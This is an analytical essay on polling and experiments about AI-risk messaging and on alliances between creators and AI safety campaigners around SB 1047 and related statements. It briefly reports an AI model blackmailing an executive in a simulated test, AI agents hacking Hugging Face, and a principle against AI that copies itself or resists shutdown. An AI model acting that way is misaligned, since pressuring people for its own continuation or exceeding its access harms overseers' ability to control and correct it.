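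For its main question, the Institute asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. In Statement A, AI serves people and does not replace them. Humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships have protection, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In Statement B, AI progresses fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Voters preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%. Among people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 73% chose it.

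The pairing probably pushed people towards A. Statement A combines half a dozen popular aims, so a voter who cares only about protecting children will choose it and then count as a supporter of strong limits on AI. Statement B, as the Institute summarises it, promises speed without mentioning anything people might want from it, such as new medicines or cheaper services. There is also no option for someone who wants fast progress under strict rules. A supporter of the AI industry could write a pair with the opposite slant, such as "AI that helps doctors cure disease" against "rules that delay treatments", and would no doubt get a very different result.

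The narrower questions are more informative. When the Institute asked only about control, 77% wanted AI to stay under human control and 11% preferred to give it more independence to gain speed and scale. In response to a separate question, 69% agreed with a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, while 9% disagreed.

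That last question asked people to agree or disagree with a single statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. The statement also didn't mention any drawbacks, and support might fall if it said that a ban could delay cures or let China take the lead. A voter who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can agree to prohibit it without giving anything up, so 69% is not the share of Americans who expect AI to threaten humanity. But wording alone can't explain a 60-point lead, which suggests that a ban would meet little popular resistance, at least until somebody campaigned against it.

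### Which messages would make people act?

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Seismic tested 18 campaign messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It surveyed 1,063 Americans and weighted the results to match the population by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

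This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes respondents choose between messages. On an ordinary five-point scale, they could give every message a five. The table gives Trippenbach and colleagues' results by theme.

| Theme | Average result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | High, and the most consistent | Women, and people aged 65 and over |
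| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Inequality | Low | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth |

Existential risk did badly in almost every demographic group, but the paper's abstract overstates the result by saying it did worst "across all demographics". The youngest group ranked it fourth out of six, and some other groups ranked it second to last.

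Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could noticeably lower a theme's average. People disliked a first-person line about an AI that was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" enough to lower the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, the average was about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A badly written line about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme mattered more than the style, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were written.

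They explain the poor result for extinction messages with three ideas from psychology: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they respond best to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of these applies to AI. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death but did better, which makes the first explanation a little doubtful. People may object more to the vagueness of the danger than to its size.

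The test also measures only relative appeal. A message that comes last of six could still persuade many people who heard it alone, and its rank depends on which other messages are tested. When Clearer Thinking, which publishes research on reasoning and decisions, had people rate 16 worries about AI, the top three were misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, none of which was among Seismic's themes.

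The taking of creators' work was not among the themes either, though the jobs theme comes close to creators' fear of replacement. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. Screenwriters and actors have unions and have already struck over AI, so they may see a more obvious way to act on a message about jobs.

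Campaigners can combine present harms and extinction warnings in one message. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial to show their reactions to messages on AI risk as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with all four groups. It began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and then to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how common this reaction is nationally. But the finding fits Seismic's, and suggests that people may accept a warning about catastrophe more readily after hearing about something that has already happened.

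### Do extinction headlines distract people?

The best evidence on whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not quietly change them to fit the results.

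The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, in June, repeated the main questions from both with 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, along with the opening lines of the articles. A second group saw headlines about present harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

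Afterwards, people rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. Without such a correction, a few differences would look real by chance.

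| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, more capable of causing harm now. Whatever headlines they had seen, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely.

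The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the one result that supports the distraction argument. After reading about extinction, people rated present harms as somewhat less significant, perhaps by comparison. The result only just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05), so it shouldn't be ignored. But Study 3, which used the same question with more people, found a small change in the opposite direction that was probably chance, so on balance the drop in Study 2 looks like a fluke.

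These experiments refute a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people stop caring about biased decisions or lost jobs. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title makes.

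Extinction warnings could still distract institutions, even if they don't distract individuals. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten without lowering either score, but a legislative committee that uses its only hearing to discuss extinction can't also use it for copyright. Newspapers have limited front-page space, and foundations have fixed budgets. Bender and Hanna complain that companies misdirect regulators, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not study. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions of funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

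The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, has said he was wrong to think that extinction warnings distract from present harms. He separates individuals' opinions from the work of policy lobbying groups, and thinks that distraction has not happened among those groups either. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, though they are generally unwilling to work together. He is credible because he used to hold the opposite view, but this is a political judgment that nobody has tested by experiment.

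The experiments were also short and are now somewhat old. People saw five headlines once, in 2024, and answered immediately. Years of warnings could have a different effect, as could a warning from someone inside the industry. The article's examples of present harm include bias, misinformation, deepfake pornography and job losses, but it does not report whether people who read about extinction cared less about artists' consent.

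### Does a frightening text make AI look more powerful?

Criti-hype is harder to test because the claim is that a warning impresses people even as it alarms them. The closest test is part of an experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, on whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited 900 Americans with no background in computer science, again through Prolific, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test.

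Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these people read a version full of human terms, and half read one without them. For instance, nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" in one version, and nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them" in the other. The wording made little or no difference. Critics of AI hype often object to human terms for AI, but this experiment suggests that reading them once does not mislead people much, though years of exposure might.

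A fifth group, of 97 people, answered questions before and after reading what Hou and colleagues call the "Doomsday" packet. It contained an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report in which Anthropic warns that its own model, Claude, tried to blackmail an executive in a simulation.

Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of a change means the answers are ten times as likely if people's views changed as they would be if those views stayed the same. A factor below 3, whether for a change or against one, counts as inconclusive.

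| Question | Change after the Doomsday packet | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good for society? | Fell by 0.40 on a five-point scale | 147,324 for a change |
| Can testing make AI safe? | Fell by 0.32 on a five-point scale | 37 for a change |
| Will AI match or replace human workers? (six questions combined) | None | 7 for no change |
| Will AI be as good as doctors within 10 to 20 years? | Fell by 4 percentage points | Inconclusive |
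| Will AI replace human experts? | Rose by about 9 percentage points | Inconclusive |

The reading made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident that anyone can test it properly, without clearly making them think it more powerful. This is evidence against criti-hype, at least as an account of ordinary readers, because these changes don't seem likely to make people more eager customers.

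Some results hint at the opposite. Critics would predict the possible rise in the belief that AI will replace experts, and a sample of 97 could easily miss a modest effect. The Doomsday group also used more human terms when describing a chatbot conversation afterwards. Their fear of losing control may have grown as well. Hou and colleagues asked more alarming questions about control after the reading than before it, such as whether people might one day be unable to turn AI off, and agreement fell in every group. It fell by 0.14 points in the Doomsday group and by 0.29 to 0.75 in the others, although the paper reports no test of this difference.

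The questions about power were also fairly modest, covering doctors, teachers and experts. Someone could finish the packet convinced that superintelligence is coming and still prefer a human teacher. The marketing argument is most plausible for investors, whom the experiment did not study. A better test would be to show people the same warning from a company's chief executive, a researcher who had resigned and a university professor, then ask what they would pay for the company's shares or software. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Hou and colleagues varied who gave the warning.

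### Fear, hope and a talk at Harvard

The tone of a warning affects what people want done about it. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, researchers compared fearful, hopeful and mixed messages about existential risk from AI with a control. The fearful message raised people's sense of the danger most. All three messages increased support for regulating AI, but the hopeful one increased it most, partly because it made people think regulation could work. The fearful message had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development, which the 2023 letter had demanded. The fearful and hopeful messages also made people more likely to say they would look for information about the risks and discuss them.

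The difference matters to campaigners because a frightened person who sees no way out may do nothing. The results also bear on the marketing argument, because even the purely fearful message increased support for regulation. Frightening the public is therefore a poor way for companies to avoid regulation, though they could still gain from rules they had helped to write, as Sacks suspects.

Longer arguments can also change people's minds, at least briefly. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on the 89 people, out of about 180, whose answers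 from before and after the event could be matched.

They asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

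People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts found the case weak, but the contrast is a reason to be careful about concluding that good arguments persuaded people. Newcomers may have learned something true that the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot gaps in the argument.

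The audience was far from typical. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a national YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement, while only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the probability of catastrophe in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Soares also had an obvious interest in the result, since he gave the talk and co-wrote the book and the paper.

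A much shorter text had a similar effect in a pilot study by Wilson. After reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% of people were at least moderately more worried about an AI catastrophe, and 56% were at least moderately more supportive of federal regulation. It is evidently not hard to raise people's concern briefly, but Seismic's search figures suggest that sustaining it is harder, since three years of warnings from famous scientists had not led many people to look the subject up.

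## Letters and declarations signed by both groups

Some creators and AI safety advocates have already supported the same bill and public statements. In September 2024, Hollywood actors, writers and directors campaigned for a California bill that safety advocates had sponsored. In October 2025 and March 2026, artists and a performers' union signed two statements from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Creators have also published their own statements, which show what they ask for when they aren't seeking safety advocates' signatures.

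### The Hollywood letter for SB 1047

The California safety bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards of their own choosing to reduce the risk that a model would cause or enable a disaster such as a severe cyberattack or a pandemic, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. The bill did not cover deepfakes or digital replicas of actors. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, was one of the bill's sponsors.

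On 24 September 2024, more than 125 people in the entertainment industry published a letter asking Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024) lists the producer Shonda Rhimes, the director Ava DuVernay, the actor Pedro Pascal and the leaders of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, among the signatories. A person in touch with the group told The Verge that one of the signatories had written the letter.

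A week earlier, Newsom had signed two bills that protect performers from the misuse of digital replicas. The signatories thanked him and wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

They also adopted the safety advocates' account of AI. They wrote that serious dangers from AI were no longer "the stuff of science fiction", and cited a letter in which more than 110 current and former employees of AI companies had warned of biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. They also said they believed in AI's "dazzling potential" for good. Their letter gives no hint that many creators think AI's output is worthless.

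The Hollywood signatories blamed "billionaire opponents" of the bill for dismissing the danger "as fantastical". Seymour and Jones make the opposite accusation, that rich technologists exaggerate the danger as marketing. In both accounts, billionaires mislead the public for money. A creator who already believes that can support a safety bill without first deciding whether billionaires are exaggerating the danger or playing it down.

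In a video for the campaign, the comedian Adam Conover accepted the marketing argument and still backed the safety advocates' bill. He said that much of the talk about a "robot uprising is fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires who run the industry "really are causing real risks".

SAG-AFTRA had already written to Newsom separately, and its letter included the creators' grievance. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024), the union described the bill's purpose as preventing disasters, but said it was alarmed because people had stolen its members' likenesses and put them into deepfake pornography. Mark Ruffalo, who signed the celebrities' letter, also mixed the two kinds of harm when he spoke for himself. In an Instagram post quoted in The Daily Dot's *Hollywood calls on Newsom to sign latest California AI bill*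 (2024), he warned that AI could aid terrorist attacks, "steal jobs" and create deepfakes.

### Newsom's veto

The legislature had passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, giving two main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. But he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

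Scott Alexander, the blogger who had answered Chiang's essay on superintelligence, attacks both objections in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. He supported the bill and drew on anonymous sources in the campaign for it. He doubts that anybody really wanted the bill to cover small models, since its supporters had exempted them to satisfy its opponents. Some safety advocates do worry about small models, so he overstates this point. But he is right that the veto left large models unregulated and did nothing about small ones.

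His answer to the objection about use is stronger. It makes sense to hold the user responsible when a law firm adapts a general model for legal work. But terrorists who adapt one to make a weapon will not obey a rule that binds only the user.

Shortly before the veto, Newsom had asked an audience which risks from AI were "demonstrable" and which "hypothetical", and said, "I can't solve for everything". He signed the two replica bills that performers wanted but vetoed the safety advocates' bill. According to The Verge's contact, some of the celebrities had suspected before the veto that Newsom signed the replica bills as "intentional misdirection", so that people would not notice when he vetoed the "big one". This was the distraction argument in reverse, with a present harm drawing attention away from a future one. The contact stressed that others in the group trusted Newsom, and nothing public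 shows what he intended.

Ruffalo and his fellow actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt responded to the veto in Time with *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake*. They began with AI's threat to their own livelihoods, then wrote that other risks "are even more alarming" and quoted the 2023 extinction statement. To explain the veto, they told readers to "follow the money". They also said that 77% of Californians had supported the bill. A more trustworthy figure comes from a poll Alexander describes, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Supporters and opponents had agreed on the poll's wording together.

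A year later, Newsom signed a different safety bill, SB 53. It makes AI companies disclose their safety procedures, protects whistleblowers and creates a way to report serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Whether the Hollywood campaign helped is unknown.

Alexander thinks the public fight between safety advocates and Silicon Valley over SB 1047 also led to friendlier coverage in left-wing magazines. Socialists had accused people like him of hyping AI on the industry's behalf, and he had taken this for a routine insult. The friendlier coverage made him wonder whether they had meant it all along, and whether it had been "their real barrier to working with us".

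If so, opposing AI companies would answer the marketing argument better than reasoning about motives would. But Alexander's best example, Current Affairs editor Nathan Robinson, doesn't support him. Robinson said he stopped regarding most claims about AI as hype because he had used the software and found it "actually very powerful". Jacobin, which Alexander also praises, published Seymour's essay two years later.

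### Which artists signed the superintelligence statement, and why

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep the technology under control, and until the public strongly supports its development.

A short introduction above the statement lists people's worries about superintelligence, starting with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment", then losses of freedom, dignity and control, then risks to national security, "and even potential human extinction". The 2023 extinction statement mentioned extinction in its opening words. Someone who fears being replaced will find that fear first in the newer list, and can sign without thinking that extinction is likely. The introduction also includes praise for "innovative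 AI tools".

The statement's signatories include the musicians Kate Bush, Grimes and will.i.am, the actors Stephen Fry, Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the film director Daniel Kwan. Emad Mostaque, who used to run the company behind Stable Diffusion, also signed. Artists who would never have joined him in a statement about AI art could join him in this one because it takes no position on that subject. Yudkowsky and Soares want this kind of coalition.

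Fry gave the same reason a safety researcher would, that superintelligence "would result in a power that we could neither understand nor control". Hardin (2026) quotes him in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, a press release for the Institute.

Gordon-Levitt gave a different reason. In a video quoted in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development Until Safety Standards Are Met*, he asked why companies couldn't build one tool to cure diseases and another for national security. He answered that a single product that does everything makes more money. He said that when big tech companies talk about building superintelligence, they mean something that would imitate a person, "seduce your kids, turn us all into slop junkies" and undermine democracy.

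Gordon-Levitt mostly describes the kind of chatbot that already existed. The Institute's text is about superintelligence, so a government could adopt it in full and still leave the slop and seductive chatbots he describes on sale. Fry and Gordon-Levitt signed the same sentence with different dangers in mind, which is what Critch means by a conflationary alliance.

Gordon-Levitt probably understood the difference, though. He had quoted the extinction statement in Time a year earlier, and in the video he also asked companies to prove that superintelligence was safe before building it. He may have chosen dangers his audience would recognise. He is also not a typical creator, since Alexander calls him a long-time effective altruist.

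About 65,000 people had signed the statement by the end of October 2025, and the total later passed 71,000. It did not lead to a law, but its authors repeated its demand almost word for word in a longer text five months later.

### How "race to replace" joins the two fears

In January 2026, about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. The Future of Life Institute had invited union officials, church leaders, progressive organisers and allies of President Trump, without telling any of them who else was coming. Nguyen reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle. The Institute released the result, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, on 4 March.

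The Institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of the Institute told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests had come to dominate other events. The Institute had once included industry leaders. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the principles it drew up at a 2017 conference.

Keeping companies out of the drafting is a practical answer to the argument that extinction warnings are marketing. Critics could object to the 2023 extinction statement because the heads of three AI companies had signed it. It is hard to call a text advertising when the people who wrote it have no AI to sell and want criminal penalties for some executives. The industry is still represented among the signatories, however. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now carries about 900 individual names, and one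 of the four displayed most prominently is Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

The preamble describes a "race to replace", in which people lose their place first as creators, and also as advisers, carers and companions, and later in most kinds of work and in making decisions, until power is concentrated in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". The passage names creators first, and it covers both their loss of work and something close to a loss of human control.

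Both groups can accept the preamble because of the word "replace," which describes both what creators say companies are doing to them and what safety advocates fear machines will do to everyone. The word doesn't imply that AI does the work well, so a person who thinks AI is bad at everything can still oppose the race. The preamble thus avoids the two groups' most direct disagreement, which is whether AI could come to outdo people.

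The declaration never uses the word "extinction", but its 33 principles include much of what safety advocates want, such as off-switches, the ban on superintelligence, and a rule against systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. The text does not explain why a rule against resisting shutdown is needed, which might puzzle readers who have never heard the argument about loss of control. Some safety advocates would consider this too great a drawback of the wording.

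The "Capability Honesty" principle requires companies to give "clear, accurate and honest representations of their systems' capabilities and limitations". Critics of hype will want this enforced to stop companies from overstating what AI can do, while safety advocates will want it enforced to stop them from hiding what it can do. This is a stronger basis for cooperation than a slogan because both groups would know exactly what they were asking for, and a regulator could satisfy one without abandoning the other.

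### What the declaration offers creators

Although the preamble names creators first, none of the principles protects their work or mentions copyright, licensing or payment for training. The only principle that mentions training data gives people power over their personal data, including the right to have it deleted from "AI training sets".

Personal data usually means information about a person, such as an address or a medical record, so a novel would not normally count. An actor might argue that a recording of their face or voice is personal data, which would give performers some protection, but the declaration has no rule about likenesses or digital replicas. "Informed consent" appears once, among the duties of AI systems that do the work of doctors, lawyers and other professionals. Creators would probably benefit most from the principle requiring labels on AI-generated material that people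 could mistake for human work.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the largest American federation of unions, supported "the spirit" of the declaration and published a supplement on the day of its release. In the supplement, the institute asks governments to "support and promote copyright and intellectual property protections". It also rejects the idea that AI adoption is inevitable and insists on "the limitations that exist for this technology", saying that AI does not supersede workers' knowledge and experience. Although the declaration's wording about AI's power was vague, the institute evidently still had doubts about it and wanted them on record.

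SAG-AFTRA supported the declaration but did not publish a supplement there. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human"*, lists it among the organisational supporters. Supporters did not have to accept every principle; in the version first issued, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. Such endorsements are also easy to overstate. Nguyen had to correct an article that, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, listed the whole AFL-CIO as a signatory when only its Tech Institute had signed.

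### What creators ask for on their own

On 22 October 2024, three weeks after the SB 1047 veto, 11,500 creators released a one-sentence statement calling the unlicensed use of creative works to train generative AI "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people who made them and saying it should not be permitted. TheWrap's *Julianne Moore, Kevin Bacon, Rosario Dawson Among 11,500 Creatives* lists the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, the musician Thom Yorke and Ted Chiang among the signatories. Members of ABBA and The Cure also signed, according to Fortune's *AI sparks backlash from ABBA, Radiohead, and The Cure* (2024).

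The advertisement that called generative AI "theft — plain and simple" was part of a second campaign, Stealing Isn't Innovation, which began in January 2026 with about 800 artists. Its organisers blamed large technology companies for using American creators' work without permission and proposed licensing as the better approach. They said people could develop AI rapidly and still respect creators' rights.

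Neither statement mentions catastrophe, loss of control or extinction, and neither attacks the people who do. The table lists them alongside the three texts that safety advocates wrote or supported.

| Text | Harm named | Who is to blame | View of AI's power | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood letter for SB 1047, September 2024 | "Grave threats", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | The bill's billionaire opponents | Great, for good and for harm | That Newsom sign the bill |
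| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Obsolescence, loss of freedom and control, possibly extinction | Leading AI companies | Could outperform all humans, if companies reach their goal | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Replacement of people, concentration of power, harm to children | AI companies, and a fringe that wants to replace humanity | Enough to replace people in most jobs | 33 principles, including the ban on superintelligence |
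| Statement on AI training, October 2024 | Lost livelihoods | Nobody in particular | Not stated | No training on unlicensed work |
| Stealing Isn't Innovation, January 2026 | Theft of creative work | Large technology companies | Rapid progress is welcome | Licences |

The statement on training is the easiest of the creators' texts for a safety advocate to sign. It makes no claims about what AI can do, and strict enforcement might slow AI development a little. Stealing Isn't Innovation is harder to sign for someone who wants to slow AI down, because it endorses rapid AI development.

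Creators who sign any of the three texts in the upper part of the table accept that AI is or could become very powerful, though the declaration states this less plainly than the others. None of the three requires safety advocates to accept that training on unlicensed work is theft. Creators have so far made most of the compromises over language. This may be because safety advocates chose the subject each time, and a text that began with copyright would require concessions from them instead.

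### What a signature shows about belief

Some people have signed documents from both sides. The actors Sean Astin and Rosie O'Donnell signed the Hollywood letter for SB 1047 and, a month later, the statement on training. Gordon-Levitt and Grimes signed both the Hollywood letter and the superintelligence statement.

A signature shows that a person is willing to be publicly associated with a text, but not which part of it persuaded them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Alexander quotes, says that some of the actors who supported SB 1047 dismissed the possibility of catastrophic risk and backed the bill because they generally disliked AI. Conover's video shows that such supporters existed. But The Verge's contact said that many of the celebrities had read the whole bill and formed opinions on particular sections. Both accounts could be true of different people, and neither Ball nor the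 contact gives numbers.

The timing of the letter is better evidence that the performers were sincere. By 24 September 2024 they already had the two laws they wanted, and several of them had publicly defended Newsom when his opponents tried to remove him from office. J.J. Abrams had given $32,400 to his 2022 campaign. The performers had nothing obvious to gain for themselves by pressing a friendly governor to sign a bill he was reluctant to approve. SAG-AFTRA had taken many positions on AI bills, but this was its first on a bill that did not directly concern its industry.

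An organisation's support for one text does not reliably predict what it will do next. On 20 March 2026, sixteen days after the declaration, the White House published a framework for AI policy that would stop states from making their own AI rules. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* reports that the union welcomed it the following week. SAG-AFTRA praised the framework's call for a federal law against the abuse of digital replicas, and agreed that courts could settle disputes over training without new legislation.

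The union's two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Congress could pass strong safety rules before overriding those of the states. But SB 1047 was a state bill, and California might not have been able to pass it under a framework like this one. In 2024 SAG-AFTRA could ask Newsom for protection from both replicas and disasters. When the White House offered protection from replicas along with limits on state laws, the union accepted.

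## Sponsored videos, films and creators' organisations

For about a decade, rich donors worried about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that some safety groups now pay online video creators to warn the general public. Creators in Hollywood have started their own AI organisation, and one of its founders produced a documentary that asks whether AI will kill everyone.

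### ControlAI's sponsored videos

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns in Britain and the United States, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million, and a SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

SciShow, an educational channel hosted by Hank Green, has almost 8.5 million subscribers, according to a University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026). Green has made YouTube videos for nearly 20 years. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from video creators.

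Other safety groups are doing the same. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced video creators for eight weeks. Some had been climate activists, and one had made videos about books. They had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could cover either automation at work or extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs. About 70% of her viewers are women, many of them in East Africa or the African diaspora, and she doubts that they would otherwise hear from AI safety advocates.

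### Does the sponsor help the AI industry?

In late 2025 Green interviewed Nate Soares for an hour about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then presented *We've Lost Control of AI*, the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025), an essay published on the personal website fromjason.xyz on 3 December, attacked both.

The essay objects that the SciShow episode relied on Anthropic, the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, then sent viewers to ControlAI's website to pressure politicians. The sponsor, sources and policy demands all came from the same circle. The essay also says that Green's argument resembled what Sam Altman and other executives tell Congress, and that the rules those executives want would eliminate free, open models that compete with their own. It compares the warnings to the ghost tours of Savannah, Georgia, which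 entertain tourists outside houses where people once kept slaves. It quotes Carl Brown, who makes the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, saying that ControlAI seems to act "as a propaganda arm of the AI industry".

The complaint about sponsorship is fair. A sponsor normally buys a minute or so in a video about something else, but this whole episode was about the sponsor's cause. Viewers who trusted Green to choose his own subjects and weigh the evidence had good reason to want him to be more independent of the sponsor.

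Some of the essay's factual claims are wrong or doubtful. It says Green was mistaken to describe the 2023 extinction statement as signed by Nobel Prize winners, and should have cited the Global Call for AI Red Lines instead. But Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis (who is also an AI executive) both signed the statement, and both won Nobel Prizes in 2024. The essay recommends the Red Lines appeal because that appeal doesn't mention extinction, but the passage it quotes begins with the claim that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities", which critics of hype tend to reject.

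The essay also reports that Green read out the extinction statement almost word for word but dropped the word "extinction". If so, his viewers heard a milder warning than the one the scientists had signed. The omission would be odd in a video paid for by ControlAI, whose *About Us* calls it a "simple truth" that humanity could go extinct. It would also fit badly with the essay's comparison to a ghost story, because Green left out the frightening part.

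The accusation that these groups want what the companies want is even weaker. The Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047, a California safety bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. Altman once asked Congress to introduce licences, but he had turned against the idea months before the SciShow episode. Political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump now attack safety advocates as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

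Those same political funds accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, and the essay's case is stronger on this point. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic. ControlAI lists its staff on its website but not its donors, so viewers can't easily judge whether anyone with a stake in an AI company helped pay for the SciShow episode. Publishing a donor list would be a simple way to answer the suspicion.

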